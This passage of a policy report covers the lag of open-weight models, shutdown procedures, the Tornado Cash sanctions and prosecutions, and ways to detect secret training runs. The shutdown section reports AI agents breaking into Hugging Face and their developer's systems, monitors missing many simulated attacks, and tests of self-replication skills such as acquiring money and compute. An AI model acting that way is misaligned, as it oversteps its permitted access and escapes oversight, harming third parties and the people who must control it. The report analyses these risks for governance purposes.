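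It therefore matters how soon open models can do what closed ones do. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. On its index of overall ability, the gap was about the same as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Open models are further behind in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six or seven months earlier.

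The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost half. If that applied to Epoch's overall figure, the lag would be seven or eight months instead of four. The post also warns that private tests may overstate the gap if the companies hosting open models run degraded versions of them. On any of these estimates, less than a year would pass between the first closed model with a dangerous ability and an open model with the same ability that anyone can copy.

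People who favor open release want AI to be a common resource that no company or government can monopolize, and note that outsiders can study an open model freely. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government monitor the risks of open models but not restrict them for now. Others would allow most releases but hold back models with particular dangerous abilities until defenses improve. UK AISI calls the time gained this way an "adaptation buffer". Strong safeguards on the leading models can create one, although the cost of building an equally capable model keeps falling. A compromise would be to publish models trained without dangerous material. UK AISI has seen early evidence that this works, but does not yet know how precisely or reliably.

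A delay seems easiest to justify for abilities such as hacking, where defenders could use the time to fix their software. But a delay would achieve little if only one country imposed it. GLM-5.3 comes from China, so a rule that bound only American companies would not have kept the leading open model for hacking off the internet.

### Emergency shutdown

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face made AI developers pay more attention to shutdown procedures. OpenAI's agents, running with weaker safeguards than its public products, also got into parts of the company's own systems. OpenAI called this a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and wrote that many other models, including open ones, would soon have similar abilities.

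OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier, because they were running on its own computers, but the people able to do so saw no reason to. One of its teams noticed worrying behavior in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

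OpenAI's new plan addresses this human delay. An automated monitor reads a model's written reasoning about its task and pages researchers and security engineers if the model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also writing clearer rules about who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. It eventually wants to make shutdown automatic for severe problems.

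OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company reached this conclusion in hindsight, and the next incident may look different. A thirty-minute delay would have been short enough in July but could be too long for an agent that can copy itself elsewhere within minutes. Automatic shutdown would be faster, but it would interrupt harmless work whenever the monitor raised a false alarm.

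A shutdown procedure that starts with a monitor's alert cannot be more reliable than the monitor, and Anthropic's results suggest how often monitors might miss an attack. The company ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks designed to be hard to catch. Axios reports that the monitor never detected half of them and detected only eight every time. The research nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed.

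Businesses that use agents can also buy a shutdown tool from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. Its "Agent Kill Switch" can halt one request, one agent or a company's whole account by blocking the passwords and permissions the agents need. This works for the reason Perez gave, that the control is outside the agent. For the same reason, MuleSoft's product, like OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitors, can stop only agents that depend on systems the company controls, so none of them would affect an open-weight model running on a stranger's machine.

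An agent could leave its developer's systems for good only if it could copy itself and keep the copies running. UK AISI tests the skills this would take, including buying computing power and passing the identity checks of financial services. On 11 of its 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there.

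UK AISI tests each skill separately, in a closed environment and where possible with simulated versions of outside services such as banks and cloud companies, so these results do not mean that a model could copy itself across the internet 60 percent of the time. A real attempt would have to succeed at every step in turn without anyone noticing. With five independent steps and a 60 percent chance at each, it would succeed about 8 percent of the time. The institute judged in its report that models were unlikely to manage this in real conditions, but its latest results are from 2025, and the models that broke into Hugging Face came a year later.

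## Tornado Cash and the law of software nobody controls

Courts have not yet dealt with an AI agent that its developer cannot stop, but they have dealt with Tornado Cash, a simpler program of that kind. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that hide where money came from. Its developers gave up the power to change the main contracts in 2020, and North Korean hackers later used them to launder stolen money. The US government sanctioned the code itself in response, but an appeals court ruled this unlawful. Prosecutors in the United States and the Netherlands charged the developers instead and won a conviction in each country.

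### A mixer that nobody operates

All payments on Ethereum are public, so anyone who learns which address belongs to a person can see what that person receives and spends. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides where a payment came from. A user pays a fixed sum, such as 10 ether, into a smart contract called a pool and keeps a secret code. Later the user sends the pool a mathematical proof that they know the code for one of the deposits, and the pool pays 10 ether to a new address. The proof does not reveal which deposit the code belongs to. If 500 people have made deposits of that size, an observer has 500 possible sources for the money.

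Mixers are useful to criminals, but also to someone who wants to donate to a cause without making their savings public. Levin, McDonald and colleagues accept in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency* that people may lawfully use mixers for privacy.

Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev launched Tornado Cash in 2019 and could at first alter its pools. They gave up that power in May 2020. More than 1,000 volunteers took part in a "trusted setup ceremony", in which each added random numbers to the mathematics behind the proofs and then deleted them. Anyone who collected all the numbers could have forged proofs and emptied the pools, but this was impossible if even one volunteer deleted theirs. The developers then transferred the right to update the pools to an address that nobody has a key to.

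Lawyers call a contract in this condition immutable. A mutable contract is one that some person or group can still change. Developers can make a mutable contract immutable, but nobody can reverse that step.

The pools therefore had a great deal of what Hu and Rong call infrastructural hardness, but the rest of Tornado Cash did not. The developers still ran the website that let people without technical knowledge use the pools, and some of the related contracts could still be changed.

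### Sanctions on a program

On August 8, 2022, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions, blacklisted Tornado Cash. The listing barred Americans from dealing with the website and 37 smart contracts, at least 20 of which were immutable. OFAC replaced it in November with a listing that covered 53 Ethereum addresses. OFAC claimed that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash, including $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean hackers. The $7 billion seems to include nearly everything that had passed through the pools, lawful or not. The prosecutors who later charged Storm alleged that he had helped criminals conceal more than $1 billion, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*.

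OFAC relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Six Tornado Cash users sued, arguing that Tornado Cash was not a foreign national or person, that the immutable pools were not property, and that Tornado Cash had no interest in them. A district court in Texas ruled for the Treasury in 2023, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed on November 26, 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*.

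The appeals court refused to defer to OFAC's reading of the law because the Supreme Court had told judges five months earlier, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, to find the best reading of a statute for themselves. The judges asked what "property" ordinarily means and concluded that it is something a person can own, and that ownership includes the right to keep others from using it. Nobody can own an immutable pool in this sense, because nobody can change it, remove it or exclude anyone from it. Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC’s Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) quotes the court's observation that the North Korean hackers could retrieve their money despite the sanctions.

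OFAC's regulations define property through a long list that includes contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". The court answered that everything on the list is something people can own or have rights in. It also said that a smart contract is not a legal contract, because a contract needs two parties and a user of the pools deals only with software. The court said the pools were not a service either, because a service requires human effort. OFAC compared the pools to patents and copyrights, which are also intangible, but the court replied that those have owners. The district court had likened smart contracts to vending machines, which also make deals automatically. According to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025), the appeals court rejected the comparison because a vending machine has an owner.

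The point about North Korea is less convincing than the rest. Sanctions forbid people to deal with something, so OFAC could punish an American for using the pools even if it could not shut them down. The pools kept running, which shows that the sanctions were incomplete, but not that the pools were outside the law. The argument about ownership is stronger, because the statute does say "property" and it is hard to name anyone who owned the pools. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) reports that many observers were nevertheless alarmed, because they thought the court had disregarded decades of deference to OFAC on national security and invited similar challenges whenever a new technology does not fit the statute.

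In a passage quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Ending the Treasury Department’s Regulatory Overreach on Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash*, the judges recognized "the real-world downsides of certain uncontrollable technology falling outside of OFAC’s sanctioning authority" but said that only Congress could fix the statute. They did not decide whether OFAC may sanction mutable contracts, or whether Tornado Cash as a whole is an "entity" that OFAC could list.

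The Treasury did not appeal. The Block's *Treasury Department lifts sanctions on Tornado Cash* (2025) notes that the district court ordered it to reverse the sanctions in January 2025. OFAC took Tornado Cash off the list on March 21. Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit’s Decision* quotes OFAC's explanation, which cites "novel legal and policy issues" and does not concede that the sanctions were unlawful. A similar lawsuit in the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, ended after the delisting without a ruling on the question. The Fifth Circuit's decision binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so a court elsewhere could still disagree.

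### An incentive to throw away the key

The ruling gives developers a reason to give up control. OFAC may be able to sanction a smart contract as property if its developers can still repair it, but probably not if they have made it immutable. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* describes a conflict with legislation on decentralized autonomous organizations, which are groups that manage their affairs through smart contracts. The legislation requires these contracts to "be capable of upgrade or amendment", so a developer who complies may expose the contracts to sanctions.

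Many such organizations keep some control over their services, and BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* suggests that the court's reasoning would not protect them. The ruling may therefore affect few existing projects. But it encourages developers to use immutable contracts, the most dangerous design when something goes wrong, because nobody can fix a flaw or stop thieves from exploiting it. Congress could remove this incentive by letting OFAC prohibit dealings with listed software whether or not anyone owns it.

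### What the sanctions changed in practice

The sanctions could not stop the pools, but they changed how companies behaved. The website went offline, and the code-hosting service GitHub removed the source code and suspended the developers' accounts. The stablecoin issuer Circle froze about $75,000 of its tokens in the listed addresses. Companies that connect ordinary users to Ethereum blocked requests to the pools.

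The pools worked exactly as they had before the August listing, but Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that the value of deposits was 68 percent lower in the 30 days after it. This before-and-after comparison has no control group, and it does not show how many people stayed away because they feared the law and how many because they could not use the pools without the website.

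Keeping the remaining transactions off Ethereum was harder. The network bundles transactions into blocks, one every 12 seconds, and different participants assemble different blocks. Some participants began to leave out any transaction involving the sanctioned addresses. Wahrstätter and colleagues (2023) found that participants who intended to comply with the sanctions had assembled 46 percent of Ethereum's blocks, and that the average wait for a Tornado Cash transaction to enter a block had risen from about 16 seconds to about 29.

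A simple calculation shows why the effect was so small. If a share c of the blocks excludes a transaction, and those blocks come in random order, the transaction needs on average

1 / (1 − c)

blocks to get through. At 46 percent this is 1.85 blocks instead of one, which matches the measured increase. If 99 percent of blocks excluded the transaction, it would still get through in about 20 minutes on average. Only near-unanimous refusal would keep the pools from working, and Ethereum's participants are spread over many countries.

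The sanctions also did not keep North Korea away from Tornado Cash permanently. The Lazarus Group moved much of its business to another mixer, Sinbad, but authorities seized Sinbad's website in November 2023. They could take Sinbad offline because people ran it on ordinary servers. In March 2024, the blockchain analysis company Elliptic reported that the group was using Tornado Cash again. The sanctions seem to have deterred cautious users and companies with something to lose more than the hackers who were their main target.

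### The trial of Roman Storm

US authorities arrested Storm in August 2023, and the Treasury sanctioned Semenov, who was outside the country, at about the same time. Money Laundering News' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Designation of Tornado Cash Immutable Smart Contracts* (2024) concludes that the government can still pursue people when it cannot sanction a technology, because every technology involves people. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* points out that the delisting left in place both the prosecutions and the sanctions on one of the founders.

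Storm faced three charges of conspiracy: to launder money, to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, and to violate sanctions by keeping Tornado Cash running after August 2022. In August 2025, after five days of deliberation, a Manhattan jury convicted him on the money transmitting charge, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the other two. Convictions on those as well would have raised the maximum to roughly 40 years, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*.

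Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him on all three charges for insufficient evidence. His lawyers argued that he had maintained a lawful tool used by ordinary people, and that the government never proved he meant to help criminals. They relied on *Cox Communications v. Sony Music*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision that an internet provider was not liable for its customers' copyright infringement, because it had neither induced the infringement nor tailored its service to it.

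Prosecutors answered that Cox had a robust system for responding to infringement, whereas Storm adopted anti-crime measures that he called "easy to bypass". They claimed that he adopted these measures to distract law enforcement, according to Bitcoinist's *Tornado Cash Legal Fight*. They also emphasized that he deployed, maintained and updated the service and collected millions of dollars in fees, although he knew that sanctioned hackers were using it.

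This argument avoids the problem that defeated the sanctions. Prosecutors had to show only that Storm helped run a business around the pools, not that anyone owned or controlled them. At a hearing on April 9, 2026, Failla asked whether creating Tornado Cash was a crime in itself. The prosecutor said no, but suggested that maintaining it could be.

Failla did not rule that day and told both sides that she had not made up her mind. Storm's conviction was therefore still open to challenge, and he remained free on $2 million bail. Prosecutors had asked for a retrial on the two undecided charges between October 5 and 12, 2026. That request is in some tension with the Justice Department's own policy. After the verdict, department official Matthew Galeotti announced that writing code without ill intent is not a crime, and that the department would not approve new prosecutions over truly decentralized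 software that only automates transactions between users.

Prosecutors have an easier case when a mixer has an operator. In September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Roman Sterlingov's conviction for operating Bitcoin Fog, as Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports. Bitcoin Fog took custody of its customers' money, so its operator could have refused a deposit or returned it. Storm could do neither with Tornado Cash's immutable pools, and the disagreement is about how much the rest of his work should count against him.

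### The Dutch conviction of Alexey Pertsev

Dutch authorities arrested Pertsev, a Russian citizen living in Amsterdam, two days after the US sanctions. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. It also confiscated cryptocurrency worth 1.9 million euros and his Porsche. Crypto Valley Journal puts the amount laundered at $2.2 billion.

Pertsev argued that nobody could control what users did with the pools. The court attributed this lack of control to his own choices, since he and his partners had built a tool that offered strong concealment and no effective checks. The judge called Tornado Cash "by its nature and design, a tool intended for criminals." Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 a court released him with an electronic monitor while he prepared his case.

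The two prosecutions treat giving up control differently. The American prosecutors put most weight on what Storm did after the pools became immutable, while the Dutch court also blamed Pertsev for designing them that way. Under the Dutch approach, a developer cannot avoid liability just by giving up control. But it risks punishing people for building useful things that criminals later adopt, and the judge's description omits the lawful users. A fairer test might depend on how much of the harm the developer could foresee and whether a practical safeguard would have reduced it.

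### The free-speech objection

Programmers publish source code partly so that others can study it and build on it. Storm's lawyers argue that convicting him "would criminalize the publication of decentralized software in violation of the first amendment", as Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports. If publishers were liable for every misuse of their code, people might stop releasing encryption and other privacy tools that dissidents and journalists need. Patrick Wilson, the general counsel of a cryptocurrency policy group, adds that no one has specified how much criminal use would make a lawful tool unlawful.

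American courts have accepted that code can be speech, but that does not protect it from all regulation. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court for New York upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. It reasoned that the government may regulate what a program does if it is not trying to suppress the ideas the code expresses. That court's decisions bind Failla, and in September 2024 she rejected Storm's claim that the First Amendment barred the charges.

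Prosecutors reply that they are punishing conduct. They say Storm ran and profited from a service, which is different from posting code for others to read. OFAC made a similar distinction in September 2022, explaining that Americans could still copy the Tornado Cash code, publish it and teach it to students. GitHub then restored the code.

This line is workable when a developer runs a website and collects fees. It is less clear when someone only puts finished code on a blockchain, because publishing the program and starting it can then be almost the same act. The claim that publishing expresses ideas seems weaker for open-weight AI models than for source code, because nobody can read the billions of numbers that make up a model. But the objection that liability would discourage useful research applies just as much to models.

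### Why an AI agent is a different case

A Tornado Cash pool acts only when a user sends it a transaction, and then does exactly what its code specifies. Its developers could predict everything it would do, though not who would use it. An AI agent selects its own actions, which its developers may be unable to predict. If hackers launder money through a pool, the hackers are the main culprits and the developers may have helped them. But if an agent steals money on its own, there may be no other criminal whom its developer could have helped.

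That would make a prosecution like Storm's difficult. All three of his charges were for conspiracy, which requires an agreement between people, and a lone developer cannot conspire with a program. Prosecutors would probably have to show that the developer intended the theft or recklessly ignored the risk. The agent's unpredictability would make intent harder to prove but recklessness easier, because releasing an agent that nobody can predict or stop is itself risky. The damage might also exceed what the developer could pay.

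Sanctions against an agent would run into some of the same problems as those against Tornado Cash. If a service requires human effort, as the Fifth Circuit held, then an agent's work may not count as one. An agent can negotiate and make a counteroffer, which the court found the pools could not do, but it isn't a legal person, so it cannot be a party to a contract. The tokens in its wallet are easier to treat as property, but OFAC would still have to show that a foreign person had an interest in them, which might be impossible if nobody owned the agent.

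The agent would also be more exposed than a pool because it needs outside suppliers to keep running. A pool costs its developers nothing to run, since Ethereum's participants keep it available as part of the blockchain and users pay for each transaction. Governments can order an agent's suppliers to stop serving it, as long as the agent can be identified as a customer. The 68 percent fall in deposits suggests that such pressure can matter even when nobody can change or remove the code.

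Developers who release an agent and then leave would be the hardest to hold responsible under the American approach. They would collect no fees, run no website and make no updates, so most of the evidence that prosecutors used against Storm would not exist. A law could make it an offense to release a dangerous agent without a working way to stop it, whatever the agent later did. Prosecutors would then have to prove only what the developer knew and built before the release.

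## Detecting and stopping an unsanctioned training run

A law against releasing AI systems that nobody can stop applies only once such a system exists, but governments could also act earlier, while a developer is still training the model. People who use an existing open-weight model skip this stage, but anyone who wants to train a more capable one needs many specialized chips, a lot of electricity and skilled staff. Whether officials would notice a training run depends on its size and on whether anyone is looking for it.

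The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has a detailed plan for finding and stopping unsanctioned training runs. MIRI believes that superintelligent AI, which would be much smarter than humans at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if developers built it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to keep anyone from building it, possibly for decades. The paper accepts that the political will does not exist yet.

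### What the draft agreement would do

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Under the draft, anyone could use up to 10^22 FLOP without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report the run beforehand, show officials the code and data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Further training of models that existed before the agreement would have a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP.

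These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and MIRI's summary of the agreement (2026) mentions an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute instead.

The draft controls chips because outsiders cannot see how many operations a developer performs. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Each country would have 120 days to find and register its clusters, and inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to their destination. Officials could use cameras inside the facilities, measure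 power use and rerun part of a computation to check that the operator had described it truthfully. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

The draft treats any unauthorized training run above the limits, including an undeclared one, as an attempt to build superintelligence. Governments would normally begin with measures such as sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips or bomb the data center. The draft calls these "Protective Actions" and allows them against companies, individuals and countries that never signed. A government that took such action would have to explain it publicly and stop once the threat had ended.

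A serious weakness of the inspection procedure is that the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own secret data centers. A country that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if the coalition's Executive Council first agreed by consensus. Those two countries would be the council's initial members. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it.

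*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an earlier draft of a worldwide moratorium. A milder plan, which *New AI safety treaty paper out* summarizes, would allow large training runs under strict audits and let an international network of safety institutes pause them. Others favor a single international laboratory. If Anyone Builds It's *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* objects that such a laboratory would not know how to build superintelligence safely either, and would still need a ban everywhere else. All these plans require a way to find undeclared runs.

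### Orbit and the high seas

The draft has no clause about orbit, but it requires each country to prevent prohibited work "within their borders and jurisdictions". The word "jurisdictions" probably covers satellites, since the state of registry keeps jurisdiction over a satellite under the Outer Space Treaty. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) is more skeptical, calling the treaty's approach a "Jurisdictional Mirage" because the treaty's drafters were thinking of weapons, not encrypted data.

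If the draft does cover satellites, it may ban most orbital data centers without mentioning them. A single Starmind satellite could carry far more than 16 H100s, so it would have to be open to physical inspection. The draft's example of an accessible site is one that inspectors can reach within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, and no satellite could meet that standard. But this is only an example, and the coalition might accept remote monitoring instead.

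No country would have jurisdiction over an unregistered server platform on the high seas, but the coalition could still try to keep chips from reaching it, because the draft presumes that governments will refuse sales to "entities outside a Party State". If that failed, a navy could seize the platform as a Protective Action. The Protective Action clause is harder to use in orbit, where destroying a satellite scatters debris. It also describes the threat as superintelligence developed "anywhere on earth", so a satellite operator could argue that it doesn't cover orbit. Adding a sentence that names outer space, as the 1963 treaty against nuclear testing does, could settle the matter. Scher and colleagues already cite that treaty for other purposes.

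National laws could have the same gap. The Space Review reports that in March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of AI data centers until the United States has strong safeguards. A moratorium that applied only on the ground would give companies another reason to move their data centers to orbit. Congress could avoid this by extending the moratorium to satellites that the United States registers.

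### Two training runs and the traces they leave

Suppose that a developer secretly wants to train a model with 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model above that level, so this would no longer be a run at the frontier. Each of the developer's chips can perform 10^15 operations a second, about as many as an H100. In practice the chips reach 40 percent of that speed, because they spend time waiting for data. With N chips, the run takes

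10^25 / (N × 10^15 × 0.4) seconds.

For 1,000 chips this is 25 million seconds, or about 289 days, and for 10,000 chips it is about 29 days. An H100 draws 700 watts, and the table is based on the assumption that cooling and other equipment double this.

| | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 289 days | 29 days |
| Price of the chips | about $31 million | about $310 million |
| Power for the chips alone | 0.7 megawatts | 7 megawatts |
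| Power with cooling and other equipment | about 1.4 megawatts | about 14 megawatts |
| Electricity for the whole run | about 9,700 megawatt-hours | about 9,700 megawatt-hours |

Checking chip sellers' records would reveal either run. Few companies make or distribute advanced AI chips, so an order for 1,000 from an unknown buyer would be easy to spot. A buyer who used several intermediaries would be harder to trace.

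The larger run would be much easier to detect from its electricity use and heat than the smaller one. A demand of 14 megawatts usually requires special equipment from the power company, which would want to know what the power was for. The site would also need a lot of visible cooling machinery. The smaller run would draw about as much power as a hospital and could fit inside an ordinary commercial building.

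Both runs might need a similar number of staff, since the difficult work is designing the model and the training method. DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek-R1 is based on, had 199 listed authors. The smaller run would be harder to notice from outside, but its staff would have to keep it secret ten times as long.

Scher and colleagues rate supply records as very useful for finding clusters of 1,000 chips or more. They say power monitoring can help foreign governments find clusters of 10,000 chips, but they don't list it as useful for 1,000. These ratings are informed judgments, since nobody has tested them by hiding data centers and sending inspectors to look.

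Their timetable for registering clusters leaves little time. Authorities would find clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Scher and colleagues assume that chips train 2.5 times as fast as in the example above, because they use less precise arithmetic and waste less time, so 10,000 chips would reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP in 1.2 days, 1,000 chips in 12 days and 100 chips in 117 days. Each of the first three deadlines falls just before a cluster of that size could finish a prohibited run begun on the first day. A developer who had started a week or two earlier might finish before authorities found the cluster.

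### How well the tools work

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought in between 100,000 and one million H100s, at least ten times as many as the larger run would need. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. The allegations led members of Congress to seek stricter controls in the year-end defense bill. Export controls would not stop a wealthy American from buying 1,000 chips legally and installing them in Ohio.

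A location check could show whether a chip has left the place where its owner claims to keep it. A server at a known site sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can solve, and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. The owner can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so only a quick reply is good evidence of the chip's location. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that chips lacked the necessary firmware (built-in control software) and that owners could decline to install it. They expect such checks to work better against ordinary smugglers than against governments.

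A developer could rent chips from a cloud company instead of buying them. Either run in the example would take about seven million chip-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour. The cloud company would notice a customer that large, even if it did not know what the customer was training. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who trained large models. A year later President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI part of this proposal. Customer checks could still be a cheap way to catch developers who rent chips, but they would miss anyone who owned them.

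Satellite images can show a large data center being built, but not the chips inside it or what they are computing. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, explains how analysts recognize these sites by their halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and cooling fans. It compares images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee with the companies' announcements and finds discrepancies. But it concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and notes that smaller ones may be inside existing buildings.

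Both runs in the example are well below that size. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic and think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with about 10,000 chips. The two views may be compatible, because governments can combine better images with heat measurements, power data and informants. A public group with commercial photographs would probably miss even the 14-megawatt site unless it had a reason to look there.

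Employees can reveal a secret training run that cameras would miss. Suppose 199 people know about the run and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^199, or about 86 percent. With 20 people, it is about 18 percent. Real employees don't decide independently, and a developer would choose people who believed in the project, so the true chances could be much lower.

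Legal protection should make reporting more likely. The draft agreement would cancel confidentiality contracts that prevent such reports, punish retaliation, and offer asylum to informants and their families. It would cover suppliers and contractors as well as employees, including, for example, a technician who repaired the cooling system. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, gives special protection only to employees who deal with the risk of serious safety incidents. The EU extends its existing whistleblower protections to people who report violations of its AI Act.

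Chips could also report on their own use. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that AI hardware send figures on its computing to a national and an international agency, which would enforce legal limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure mechanisms of this kind need two to five years of development, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress. They want inspectors at the data centers until such mechanisms exist. One simple measure, which works only at sites inspectors have found, is to connect the chips with slow cables, because training usually needs much faster connections than running a finished model.

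### Laws and pledges

Officials could learn of a run more easily if developers had to report it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It would not have covered either run in the example, since each uses a tenth of the training limit and at most a tenth of the cluster limit.

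The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. If the developer doesn't, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These duties apply to developers who offer their models in the EU. The Act would probably not cover someone who trained a model in secret and loaded it onto a satellite without offering it in the EU.

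California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, which the 1,000-chip cluster would need almost eight years to reach. Its main duties and its fines of up to $1 million per violation apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same compute threshold and requires large developers to register with the state. Its fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer who failed to register could be penalized only after officials found out.

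Illinois has its own law, SB 315. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects the laws of these three states, together with those of Colorado and Texas, to remain the standard companies have to meet. These laws are useful for supervising well-known companies, but they are poor tools for finding a secret run because a state can enforce its law only against a developer it knows about and has jurisdiction over.

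The White House Accord of September 2026 requires even less. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with Trump. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as voluntary and largely reliant on measures such as internal and external safety audits. The accord may improve safety at the companies that signed, and it could lead to binding rules later. But it doesn't cover developers who haven't signed, and signatories face no legal penalty for breaking it.

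Congress had made little progress on AI legislation before the midterm elections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One of the bills would require developers of advanced AI to disclose information, report incidents and undergo outside audits. In November the Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and they take control in January 2027. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five leading AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, but the request is not binding and covers only well-known companies.

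Any new law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Bipartisan proposals such as the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act have an advantage there, according to National Law Review. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring says Congress may restrict chip exports even before the new members arrive. Of these measures, chip controls would do the most to expose an undeclared developer, because they create records that don't depend on the developer's cooperation.

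A bill that Anthropic drafted could miss such a developer. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic's underlying plan would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A billionaire with no AI revenue could buy the 10,000 chips in the example for $310 million and remain exempt. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of enormous damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer. Those grounds do not include deliberately placing a model beyond reach, though a judge might treat that as an escape.

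High revenue thresholds protect startups from paperwork, which is a reasonable aim. A law could keep those thresholds for safety plans and audits but require anyone who owns a large chip cluster to register it, whatever their revenue. This would add little work for most startups, since they rent their chips. Failing to register would be an offense that the police could investigate before anyone had finished training a model.

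### Can detection keep working?

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 289 days to train on 1,000 chips today would need 333 chips to train in the same time next year, 37 in three years and 12 in four. Twelve chips would be below the draft's registration limit, and the police could not find them by looking for substations.

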